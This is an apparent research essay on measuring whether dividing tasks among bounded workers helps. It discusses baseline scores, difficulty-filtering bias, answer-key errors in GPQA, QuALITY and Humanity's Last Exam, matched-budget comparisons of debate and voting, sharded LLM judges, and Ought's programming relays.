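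A current leading model therefore can't serve as the bounded worker on Diamond. W is 96%, so splitting the questions among copies of GPT-6 Astra could raise the score by at most four points. Experimenters could use a much weaker model, but they would have to measure its score themselves, and their conclusions would apply only to workers of that strength. Capping the amount of reasoning might also lower a strong model's score, but it would limit the model's effort rather than its knowledge of chemistry.

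Among people, the gap between experts and non-experts may well have survived. Better models don't change how much organic chemistry a physicist knows, and there is no particular reason to think that someone working without AI would do better on GPQA now than when its makers tested it. The hard part is keeping that person away from AI help, including the AI answers in search results. Zhang and colleagues told their web-only group to use a search setting that hides these answers.

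Questions can also leak. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full on the web, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. An outsider who finds the answer this way raises W without knowing more about the subject. Experimenters who want to rely on GPQA's human gap should therefore test a few new outsiders under their own rules, on questions whose wording doesn't lead straight to a published answer, and check that the score is still close to 34%.

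## What filtering for difficulty does to a question set

QuALITY's HARD questions and GPQA Diamond both consist of questions that most of the people who tried them got wrong. Some questions pass this filter only because those people were unlucky, which makes W look lower than it is. Others pass because the official answer is wrong or the question has no single right answer. Even an expert will usually miss those, so R can't reach 100%.

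### How luck makes questions look hard

Suppose a timed reader has a 50% chance of solving any question in a large set, so no question is harder than another. Five readers try each question, and the experimenters keep the questions that at most two of them solve. Five answers can be right or wrong in 32 equally likely ways. One of these has no correct answers, five have one, and ten have two, so the filter keeps 16 in 32, or half of the questions.

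On the questions the experimenters keep, the average number of correct answers per question is (1 × 0 + 5 × 1 + 10 × 2)/16, or about 1.56 out of five. The five readers therefore score 31% on this half, but new readers would score 50%, because these questions are no harder than the rest.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually due partly to luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next attempt. An experimenter who used 31% as W and then tested a decomposed system on the same questions would see a gain of 19 points, even if the system were no better than a single reader.

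More readers make the error smaller but don't remove it. With 25 readers per question and the same majority rule, the readers used for filtering would score 42% on the questions kept, while new readers would still score 50%. A stricter rule makes the error larger. If the experimenters kept only the questions that all five readers missed, those readers would score 0%.

In practice some questions are harder than others, and the filter tends to keep the harder ones. Suppose a reader has a 30% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 70% chance on the other half. With five readers, 84% of the questions that pass the filter are from the harder half. The filtering readers would score 25.4% on the questions kept and new readers would score 36.5%, so W would be 11 points too low instead of 19.

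### Below chance on GPQA Diamond

Keeping only questions that non-experts happened to miss can even push their score below chance. Suppose three non-experts each have a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, and the experimenters keep the questions that at most one of them solves. All three fail 28.7% of the time (0.66³), and exactly one succeeds 44.4% of the time (3 × 0.34 × 0.66²), so the filter keeps 73% of the questions. The average number of correct answers on these is 0.444/0.732, or 0.61 out of three. The non-experts therefore score 20% on the kept questions, which is below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. New non-experts would score 34% on the same questions.

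GPQA Diamond contains only questions that most of the non-experts missed, as Zollicoffer and colleagues note. The usually quoted non-expert score on Diamond is about 22%, close to the 20% in this example. The filter alone could produce this below-chance score, even if the wrong options aren't especially tempting. If Diamond questions are harder than the average GPQA question, a new group of non-experts would probably score between 22% and 34%.

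Diamond was also filtered for questions that experts got right, which distorts R in the other direction. If every expert had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, and a set included only questions that two experts had both solved, those two would score 100% on it and new experts would average 65%. Calculating headroom from both groups' scores at the filtering stage would give 80 points, but new experts and non-experts would differ by only 31.

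### Whether the HARD questions are really harder

The share of QuALITY questions labeled HARD, about half, doesn't show that the questions differ in difficulty. Timed annotators averaged 48.2% accuracy. If they had the same 48.2% chance of answering every question correctly, about 53% of the questions would be labeled HARD by luck alone.

The individual answers would be more informative. If each of the five readers had a 50% chance of solving any given question, all five would miss about 3% of the questions and all five would solve another 3%. Much larger shares would mean that some questions are harder than others.

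Questions that hurried readers get wrong tend to be harder for others too. The best evidence comes from people and models that had no part in the labelling. Pang and colleagues recruited new readers, who worked without a time limit and were about 8 points less accurate on HARD questions than on EASY ones, a difference nearly three times its standard error. The best model scored 46% on HARD questions and, by implication, about 64% on EASY ones.

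Only part of the difference comes from the stories. A model that saw just the questions and options also did about 10 points worse on HARD questions than on EASY ones. Some questions may be HARD because readers who run out of time and guess tend to choose a plausible wrong option.

### Measuring the baseline again

Experimenters can correct for luck by estimating W with workers who took no part in the filtering but are of the same kind and work under the same limit. A random sample of a few hundred of QuALITY's HARD questions would be enough.

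If new readers are too expensive, the experimenters can reuse the old answers. For each question, they set aside one of the five readers and use the other four readers' answers to decide whether to keep the question. If they keep it, they count only the answer of the reader they set aside. They repeat this for each reader. If readers have a 50% chance of answering every question correctly, this method gives a score of 50% on average, because a reader's luck never affects which of her answers count. The result strictly applies to a filter with four readers, but one with five should behave similarly.

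New workers should also get the same time as the filtering workers. On *LiveBrowseComp*, the filtering workers had 30 minutes per question, while the new people could work for two hours or more and solved 31% of the questions. The scores therefore can't show how much of the 31% came from the extra time and how much from the filtering workers' bad luck.

### How wrong answers collect in a filtered set

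Answer-key errors remain a problem even with new workers. If the official answer is wrong, any worker who finds the right one gets no credit, so the question looks hard every time.

Keeping only the questions a worker misses raises the share that have wrong official answers, and a better worker raises it further. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong official answers, and that a worker solves 80% of the sound ones. The worker misses 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so faulty questions make up 21% of the filtered set instead of 5%. If the worker solves 95% of the sound questions, just over half of the filtered set is faulty.

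QuALITY shows slight signs of this problem. Individual annotators judged HARD questions answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time and EASY questions 95.1% of the time, so some of the untimed readers' 8-point gap may come from faulty questions rather than difficult ones. The problem would have been worse if Pang and colleagues had relied on the writers' answers. The majority vote differed from the writer's answer on 274 of 7,620 questions, or about 4%, and a filter that keeps the questions workers get wrong would have kept most of those.

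### Expert agreement as a limit on scores

Up to 26% of GPQA's questions may be faulty, so the GPQA paper suggests treating the remaining 74%, the experts' adjusted agreement rate, as a limit on meaningful scores. If models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the answers to faulty ones, improvements up to 74% show that a model knows more science, but improvements beyond that may not.

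The 74% limit affects how much credit a decomposed system should get. Suppose one worker scores 34% on the full collection and the system scores 54%. The system has closed 30% of the 66-point gap between the single worker and a perfect score, but half of the 40-point gap between the single worker and the limit.

GPQA Diamond should have a higher limit because its questions were selected for expert agreement. But experts can match an answer for the wrong reason, so GPQA puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%. GPQA's makers thought such accidental matches were rare but had not measured how often they happen.

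A rough calculation supports a figure near the top of that range. Suppose that 20% of the collection is faulty and that experts match the official answer on a quarter of the faulty questions. If their overall accuracy is 65%, they must get 75% of the sound questions right. Sound questions that two experts both answer correctly would then make up 45% of the collection (0.8 × 0.75²), and faulty questions on which both match the official answer would make up 1.25% (0.2 × 0.25²). Only about 3% of the questions on which both match the official answer would therefore be faulty. If the faults are predictable enough for experts to match the official answer on half of the faulty questions, the figure rises to 12%.

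Requiring experts to agree therefore removes most of the errors that get through when questions are filtered only for failure.

Checking an expert's reasoning is stricter than checking only the chosen option, because an expert can reach the official answer through faulty steps. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions for research on oversight, includes 191 of the 198 Diamond questions. Experts reviewed a step-by-step solution to each question and revised or rewrote it where needed to make every step correct. They worked from the question writer's explanation, which may have made them too ready to accept it. The seven omitted questions aren't necessarily faulty.

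Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* also reports that GPT-6 Astra scores about 96%, which suggests that a model can work out most of Diamond's official answers. If a quarter of those answers were wrong in unpredictable ways, no model could score that high without having seen them in training. The score doesn't rule out faulty questions whose official answers a model can still work out.

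### Why a flawed set can still be useful

According to GPQA, a test can be useful even if many of its questions contain errors. Errors mainly make it harder to distinguish between models at the top of the scale. If 26% of the questions are faulty, the test can still distinguish a model that knows 40% of the material from one that knows 60%.

Workers can often find the intended answer even when a question is faulty. One GPQA question about quantum computing refers to the Kraus operators of a state, although only channels have them, and contains a mistake in one of its formulas. One expert still accepted the official answer, and a physicist who contacted the makers after publication could tell which option was correct because it was the only one that met certain mathematical conditions.

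Above the limit, a rising score increasingly reflects skill at guessing what the question writer had in mind. GPQA describes this as an interesting ability in its own right, but it could distort a decomposition experiment. A single worker who sees the whole quantum question can rule out the other three options. A worker who receives only the subtask of calculating one operator will calculate it correctly and get a result that matches none of the options, so the decomposed system would lose a point.

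The makers also argue that measuring the right ability matters more for a test than having perfect answers. Experts can agree very closely on the answers to questions taken from the web or written by a model, but those questions may test something less relevant.

The research organisation Epoch AI recently corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it maintains. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Comparing D with W on the same questions may therefore still be reasonable when many answers are wrong. The share of the headroom that decomposition closed is less reliable, because it depends on R.

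### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain how they used models to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the exam's 2,500 questions. Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question with a short written answer qualified if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question qualified if no more than one model succeeded.

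The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. If 3% of the attempts had wrong official answers and all of these passed, they would make up 16% of the questions that passed. Contributors could win $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A contributor who had made a subtle mistake would see every model fail and might reasonably conclude that the question was excellent.

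Experts with graduate degrees then reviewed the questions, but the makers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full. Instead, the makers audited samples of 200 questions by having students from leading US universities solve them from scratch. When a student disagreed with the official answer, organisers, question writers and auditors discussed it until they agreed. After the first round, the makers removed or revised similar questions and audited a new sample. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the final public answers. With a sample of 200, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 20%.

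FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, got a higher figure. It checked 321 chemistry and biology questions using its agent Crow and independent experts. According to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to how the exam's makers selected questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

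The exam's makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. They give good reasons for using several reviewers. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some answers also come from contributors' own experiments, so a search of published work can't confirm them.

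That second reason supports the answers' correctness but makes the questions worse for testing decomposition. If an answer depends on an unpublished experiment, a group of workers may have no way to reach it, however well they divide the task. Such a question affects the decomposition test in the same way as an answer-key error, even though its answer is correct.

The largest audit covers all 2,500 questions. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge each question, its answer and the accompanying solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times so the researchers could compare their answers with the official one. In-house experts then made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for others, of which 1,143 were revised. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

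Zhai and colleagues accepted questions only when they saw no serious ambiguity, and a question could end up in the uncertain group because the team lacked the right specialist. These numbers therefore don't mean that 73% of the exam is wrong.

The effect on scores better shows how much the errors matter. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and they gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If those questions accounted for the whole improvement, they would make up about 18% to 33% of the set, roughly in line with the smaller audits.

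Some of the gain may come from the audit's method. Models helped identify suspicious questions and sometimes proposed repairs, so the experts may have changed official answers towards the answers models tend to produce. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' output only as supporting evidence, but a group of experts who never saw it would provide a more independent check.

### Hard for one worker in particular

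A filter keeps the questions that the filtering workers miss, but other workers may miss different ones. Suppose models A and B each solve 60% of a large set. Their strengths overlap, so B solves 75% of the questions that A solves and 37.5% of those that A misses. If experimenters keep only the questions that A misses, and A fails them again, A scores 0% and B scores 37.5%, so B looks far better even though the two did equally well on the original set.

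This can make decomposition appear to work when it doesn't. If A is the unassisted worker and the decomposed system uses both models, the system can gain up to 37.5 points just by passing whole questions to B. The experimenters would need to measure W for B as well. They could also filter against both models, or choose questions using a third model not used in the experiment.

The models used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam failed most of them again on the finished exam, so luck explains little of their failure. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the low scores are "partially by design", and the models score above zero partly because their answers vary from run to run. But models also fail a question on every run when its official answer is wrong,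 so the low scores don't show how many questions are sound.

The exam wasn't noticeably harder for the models used to filter its questions than for a similar model that wasn't used. DeepSeek R1, the outside model, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, about the same as o1, one of the filtering models, scored on the whole exam. Newer models did much better, with GPT-5 reaching 25.3%, although their developers could have seen the published questions.

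None of this shows that the questions are hard for people. The exam's makers accepted trivia and questions about local customs, which every model could get wrong but someone who grew up in the right place could answer easily. They also looked for questions that models could answer with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. This made the exam harder mainly for people who don't already know the answers and would have to search for them.

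Pang and colleagues considered filtering QuALITY against a model and decided not to. Models did so badly on the questions that writers could have learned little from the failures about which questions were difficult, and the resulting set might have been less useful for testing a wide range of models. Writers instead tried to write questions that people with 45 seconds and a search box would get wrong. If the bounded workers in a decomposition experiment each read one page without a time limit, the HARD label only roughly predicts how they will do, and the experimenters have to measure W with readers under the same conditions.

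## One worker against the same total effort

Suppose twelve people with ten minutes each answer a difficult question by dividing it among themselves. To show that a single worker fails at it, experimenters could test one person who has ten minutes, one person who has two hours, or twelve people who each spend ten minutes on the whole question and then vote, but each test supports a different claim.

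W is the score of one person working for ten minutes. A low W shows that the question is too hard to answer within that limit. But the group spent 120 minutes on the question, so if it scores higher, that may be because of the extra effort rather than how its members divided the work.

A matched-budget baseline tests whether a group does better only because it puts in more total effort. For example, twelve workers each try the whole question alone and then vote on the answer, using as much total time as a group that divides the question. If the group beats their vote, extra effort alone doesn't explain the gain, and dividing the question probably helped.

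One person with two hours is also a matched-budget baseline, but if time was the only limit, two hours may be enough for her to score close to R. A group that only equals her score has still done what none of its members could do in ten minutes, but it hasn't shown that dividing the work is better than giving it all to one person. That stronger claim matters to someone choosing between twelve short runs of a model and one long run, but less to oversight researchers, who often use a ten-minute limit to stand in for a limit that nobody can remove.

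### What a vote adds

Bowman and colleagues had four people answer the same questions separately, so they could compare individual scores with a vote.

| Accuracy reported by Bowman and colleagues | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people working alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

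Bowman and colleagues weighted the votes by confidence. An answer chosen with 60% confidence got a probability of 60%, and the remaining options split the other 40% equally. The researchers then multiplied the four people's probabilities for each option and took the option with the highest product. Someone who marked 25%, the lowest confidence available, had no influence on the result.

Among people working alone, the vote added almost nine percentage points on MMLU but only 1.4 on QuALITY. Voting raises accuracy on questions that most voters would get right and lowers it on questions that most would get wrong. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of answering one question correctly and a 30% chance on another, and the group succeeds if at least two of them are right. The group succeeds 78% of the time on the easier question and 22% on the harder one, so its average across the two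 is 50%, the same as each person's.

The QuALITY voters may also have had little information to combine, since none had time to read the story. Their confidence was also poorly calibrated, differing from their accuracy by an average of 17 points, compared with 6 on MMLU.

When people could use the model, the pattern reversed, and the vote added nine points on QuALITY but less than three on MMLU. Experimenters therefore can't measure the benefit of voting on a set of questions with one kind of worker and assume that it applies to others.

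The measured benefit of the model's help depends on the baseline. On MMLU, the four assisted voters scored 21 points higher than one person alone, but only 12 points higher than four people who voted without the model. On QuALITY, the lead is 36 or 37 points with either baseline.

Four people with five minutes each spend 20 minutes in total, which is enough for many people to read a whole QuALITY story. One person with 20 minutes would probably have scored far above 50%, although Bowman and colleagues didn't test this. On MMLU, which had no time limit, more time would probably have helped much less. Either a vote or a single long attempt may be the stronger baseline, depending on the task, so experimenters should test both.

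Voting is also difficult when people write their own answers, because few answers will match word for word. For such tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a baseline in which several models answer separately and another model reads all the answers and selects or combines them.

### When many workers beat one

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out mathematically when dividing a budget among many workers is better than giving it all to one. In their model, a group can do badly because its members make the same mistakes, because messages lose information, or because no member can read everyone's messages.

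Suppose three workers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 52% of the time, which is 2 points above chance. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 53% of the time, so the margin above chance grows by half. Taking the majority verdict of three such groups increases the margin by about half again. But if the workers always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't improve accuracy. And if whoever counts the votes misreads one vote in five, the majority is right only 51.8% of the time, and each further round of voting brings accuracy closer to 50%.

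The alternative is to have one worker put in three times the effort. In the model, her margin above chance grows in proportion to x^β, where x is her effort and β describes how quickly she improves. Tripling her effort multiplies the margin by 3^β. If β is above about 0.37, this factor is more than 1.5 and she beats the three independent voters. Voting is therefore better only on tasks where one person soon stops improving.

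Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations built on its own assumptions. To apply it, researchers would have to measure the overlap in errors, the loss in messages and β for their own workers.

### When a gain counts

Total effort is hard to match exactly, because a system can use more of one resource and less of another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of separate attempts, and the use of outside tools. For example, twelve people working in parallel for ten minutes use as many person-minutes as one person working for two hours, but much less elapsed time.

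Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks researchers to declare, before they see the results, which resources they will match. A system shows a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. If a baseline scored at least as well as the system without using more of any declared resource, the result rules out a gain. If the system beats a baseline that used less or loses to one that used more, the comparison doesn't show whether coordination helped.

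An experiment on debate by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) shows how the rule works. Five models answered separately and then discussed their answers. On average, one run of one model scored 67.0%, the debate scored 71.5%, and a vote on the five initial answers scored 74.7%. The vote must have taken less computation than the whole debate, because those answers were the debate's opening round. The discussion therefore produced no gain in these average scores.

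In a similar comparison, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that a single Qwen model scored 66.7% on hard MMLU questions when it was allowed to write ten times as much as usual and told to work carefully and check its answer. It wrote only 619 tokens on average, while a debate used 17,401 and scored 60.7%. If the single model had scored 55%, the debate's lead wouldn't have counted as a gain, because the single model stopped long before it had used as much effort. Experimenters have the same problem when they offer someone two hours and she leaves after 30 minutes.

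The instructions can also lower the score. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, a Ministral model scored 24.7% with the ordinary prompt but 18.7% with the larger budget and the careful-work prompt, so the long attempt understated what one worker can do.

Counting attempts can underestimate how many tokens a group uses. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of a small Llama model debated for three rounds, making 15 calls to the model. Each copy also had to read the others' messages, so the debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. It scored 56.7% on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A vote of 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference includes an advantage for debate of up to 3.5 points.

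Beating a matched-budget baseline isn't always enough either. In the same paper's hidden-profile experiment, copies that each held some of the facts scored 18.2% when they debated, while a vote of 30 separate answers scored 1.0% with almost the same number of tokens. But guessing would have scored 25%, and one copy with all the facts scored 92.5%. The vote was a weak baseline because the facts that every copy shared misled most voters in the same way. Debate scored 24.8% even when the copies received messages about unrelated questions, so its lead over the vote doesn't show that the copies combined their facts.

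### An audit of published gains

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also examined nine published studies of systems that use several models. Five of the studies compared the same systems with both a single answer from one model and repeated sampling, in which the model answers several times and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combines the answers. The system beat the single answer in 123 of these paired comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 it failed to beat repeated sampling.

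Only 15 of those 53 gains had been clearly larger than statistical noise, so many may never have been real. Some of the other 70 gains are unproven, because the system often used more resources than the repeated sampling did. Across the nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi judged that 356 of the 516 set-ups failed to beat a suitable baseline and 51 beat one. The available comparisons didn't settle the remaining 109.

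These counts don't show how often coordination helps in general. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 set-ups. Many of the systems were debates in which every model received the whole question, so the results are better evidence about discussion than about dividing a task.

The audit also shows that the choice of baseline can matter more than the method. Ke and colleagues reported that their method beat their own baselines by 8.9 points, but in the later audit it scored 2.4 points below the baseline.

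Effort spent choosing a design counts too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated researchers who try 20 designs, none of which has a real advantage. When the comparison ignored the effort spent on this search, it wrongly certified a gain 24.6% of the time. A team that tries 20 ways of splitting a task should test the best one on new questions.

### Whether dividing a task can add information

Tran and Kiela's claim that an ideal reader of the whole input can do at least as well as a group rests on a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single worker can see, and M the messages that a group produces from C. Then

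I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. Whatever the group does to C, its messages can't reveal more about the answer than C already does. The lowest possible error rate for someone who sees C is therefore no higher than for someone who sees only M.

The argument requires the messages to come only from C. If one of the workers looks up a fact or runs a program, the result may contain information that the single worker lacks. The parity example, in which three workers each hold one bit, doesn't contradict the argument, because C would contain all three bits.

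The inequality also assumes that the single worker makes perfect use of C. The number 8,633 determines its factors, 89 and 97, so a note that states them adds no information in this sense. But the note would help someone with only ten seconds to find them. The inequality therefore doesn't show who will do better when everyone has limited time to think, so Tran and Kiela turned to experiments.

### Equal thinking budgets

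Researchers compared single models with several kinds of groups on four-step MuSiQue questions and on FRAMES, another set of multi-step questions. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and final answer.

Two of the groups used decomposition. In the sequential group, a planner broke the question into ordered steps, each worker did one step and passed on its result, and a final model combined the results. In the parallel group, workers solved separate subtasks at the same time. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and both sets of questions.

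| Thinking-token limit | One model | Sequential steps | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The groups led only at 100 tokens, where Tran and Kiela found that no system produced useful reasoning. At 500 tokens and above, the single model had the highest average, though some of the differences were within statistical uncertainty. At 10,000 tokens, debate almost caught up, but the two forms of decomposition remained about 3 to 4 points behind.

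Some individual models were exceptions. On MuSiQue, debate between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3 to 5 points higher than one copy at every limit of 500 tokens or more. Much of that lead disappeared when Tran and Kiela kept the single model's token limit the same but told it to consider several interpretations of the question before answering.

Models often used much less than the limits allowed. With a cap of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 thinking tokens when it worked alone and about 530 in the sequential group. It still scored higher alone, at 33.1% compared with 28.7%. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the unequal use makes this result stronger evidence against a gain from the group, at least if thinking tokens are the declared resource. The same imbalance would have weakened a result in the group's favour.

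In that test, the single model missed 786 of the 1,175 questions, and the sequential group solved 72 of those. This doesn't show that those 72 questions need decomposition, because the single model also solved 124 that the group missed, and it might have solved some of the 72 on another attempt. Experimenters would have to run both systems several times to show that any particular question does.

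### When one model uses its context badly

Tran and Kiela predicted that groups would become more competitive when a single model can't make good use of its input. They tested this by damaging the input for Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, with a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they masked 30% of the input tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single model did better than the sequential group, but at 70% the group did better.

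Other kinds of damage didn't produce the same reversal. When Tran and Kiela deleted 70% of the input, the single model kept a small lead. It also stayed ahead at every level when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. Tran and Kiela conclude that groups help most when relevant information is hard to tell from misleading information, rather than whenever the input is long.

Real documents seldom have 70% of their words replaced at random. The single model kept its lead when irrelevant sentences were added instead, and those documents are more like the long texts in many decomposition experiments. The experiment therefore supports the predicted mechanism but gives little evidence that dividing an ordinary long document will help. A test with much longer documents could still give a different result.

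### Judges with long checklists

A worker can also struggle because it has to make too many decisions at once. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, had language models judge work against long lists of criteria. They compared one judge that handled the whole list with several judges that each saw all the evidence but handled only part of the list.

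In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 judged legal documents from 13 tasks on the same criteria lawyers had used to grade them, with the full source contract in view. Akinwande and colleagues measured its agreement with the lawyers by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. One judge scored 0.612, one judge with the full budget scored 0.628, and judges that each took four criteria scored 0.655.

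The lead over the full-budget judge is only 0.027, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.052. The gap was larger in a test where judges checked whether a submission had replicated a research paper. With 116 criteria and using the same model throughout, one judge scored 0.604, one judge with the larger budget scored 0.598, and separate judges who divided the list scored 0.789.

Akinwande and colleagues explain these results by treating attention as limited. In their model, the chance that a judge catches a failure is

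ρ × g(b/n) × h(n),

where b is the judge's budget and n the number of criteria. The factor ρ is the chance that the evidence reveals the failure at all, g rises with the budget per criterion, and h stays near 1 until n exceeds the judge's capacity and then falls. A larger budget raises g but does nothing for h, while dividing the list raises h. Tran and Kiela's inequality doesn't rule this out, because one judge may have all the necessary information and still fail to check every criterion.

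How many questions one judge could handle before dividing the work helped depended on the judge. On clinical trials, a single judge had to answer up to 22 questions about possible bias. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, improved from 0.340 to 0.416 when separate judges took one question each, while giving one judge a larger budget made no difference. Two stronger models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, showed no clear gain from division, however many questions each judge took. In the legal test, however, 20 criteria were too many even for Opus 4.8. Its agreement as a single judge fell from 0.672 with four criteria to 0.538 with 20.

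Some long lists didn't overload the judges. Claude Opus 4.8 could check 64 separate software patches in one call without getting worse. Splitting up the work didn't improve simple checks of facts about people's lives. On lists of multiplications, a single Haiku judge found every error once it had a larger budget and instructions to work step by step.

The budgets in the main comparisons are less equal than Akinwande and colleagues suggest. Every judge in a divided panel rereads the evidence. With 20 criteria in groups of four, five judges would each read a typical 34,000-token contract, while the full-budget judge would read it once. In the replication test, the full-budget judge could write at most 8,000 tokens, while 116 separate judges could write up to 1,500 each. The separate judges probably wrote far less than that, since each had only one verdict to return.

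The divided judges' lead therefore wouldn't count as a gain under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule if total tokens were the declared resource. A closer control would have five judges each read the whole contract and grade every criterion, then pool their verdicts. Akinwande and colleagues describe this control, but it wasn't one of the three conditions in the legal test.

The criteria were also separate from the start, so nobody had to work out how to split the task or combine dependent answers. In a MuSiQue question, however, a worker often can't start the second step without the answer to the first. This difference may be why dividing the work helped with checklists, while the single model did better in most of Tran and Kiela's comparisons.

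Smaller pieces weren't always better, even for checklists. In the replication test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.697 when one judge handled all 116 criteria and 0.734 when each judge handled one. With groups of 32 criteria, it scored 0.860 and used less than a twentieth as many input tokens as with one criterion per judge. An experimenter who tested only the finest split would have concluded that dividing the work hardly helps.

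## Floor and ceiling effects

Suppose one worker answers 2% of a set of questions correctly and a decomposed system answers 3%. On an easier set, the worker scores 97% and the system 98%. An experiment of ordinary size probably wouldn't detect either difference. But the system might be far better than the worker on questions of medium difficulty, which neither set contains.

Scores in every condition can be so low (a floor effect) or so high (a ceiling effect) that they don't reveal a real difference between methods.

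A ceiling leaves little headroom between W and R. If W is 97% and R is 99%, even a method that closes the whole gap gains only two points. A floor can arise in two ways. R may be as low as W, for example because nobody can solve the questions, which also leaves no headroom. Or R may be high, but the decomposed system has too little time or skill to finish anything. The headroom is then large, but a system that gets nine-tenths of the way to an answer scores the same as one that makes no progress.

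A null result at the floor or the ceiling leaves open whether dividing the work helps. But each effect hides changes in only one direction. A score of 97% can't rise much, but it can fall a long way, so a score of 98% after dividing the work shows that the division did little harm.

### The relay experiment

In autumn 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took part in relays that Ought used to explore decomposition. They worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. One was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both over to someone new to the problem. A relay ended when a player's answer matched the website's.

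The players worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. The researchers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The relay spent an average of only 72 minutes on each problem, which may explain why these figures look bad for it. One person might need that long, and the researchers had expected a relay to be substantially slower. They also had too few players for 40 problems. By Ought's count, 15 of the problems had fewer than five turns, or less than 50 minutes of work.

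R is also unknown, because nobody had the players try the same problems alone. Ought pointed out that some players couldn't have solved them. When players lack the skill to solve a problem alone, a failed relay doesn't show that passing the problem around caused the failure.

Most players were also new to the format. They needed several attempts to learn that a relay goes better when each player leaves clear notes and a manageable next step, rather than trying to get as far as possible. One player recalled ten-page documents with no clear next step, and a few turns spent entirely reading. The researchers concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone, at least on these problems.

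They also didn't measure W. If no player could have solved any of the problems in one ten-minute turn, four out of 40 is a small gain over one bounded worker.

Counting only solved problems also hid how far some relays got. One reached an answer that was wrong by about 0.00000001. Another still had a one-line bug after 41 players and nearly seven hours of work. The bug suggests that ten-minute turns are too short to find some errors, because a player may first need to understand both the problem and the whole program.

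### A trial in which almost nobody finished

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 77 novices with access to language models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The 95% interval for the models' effect on completion runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. A large rise is therefore unlikely, but a rise of 6 points would nearly double the number of novices who finish. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the models had raised completion to about 22%.

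The intermediate results were more informative. Novices with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, although a gap of that size could be chance. Hong and colleagues also analysed how far people got through the steps within each task. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

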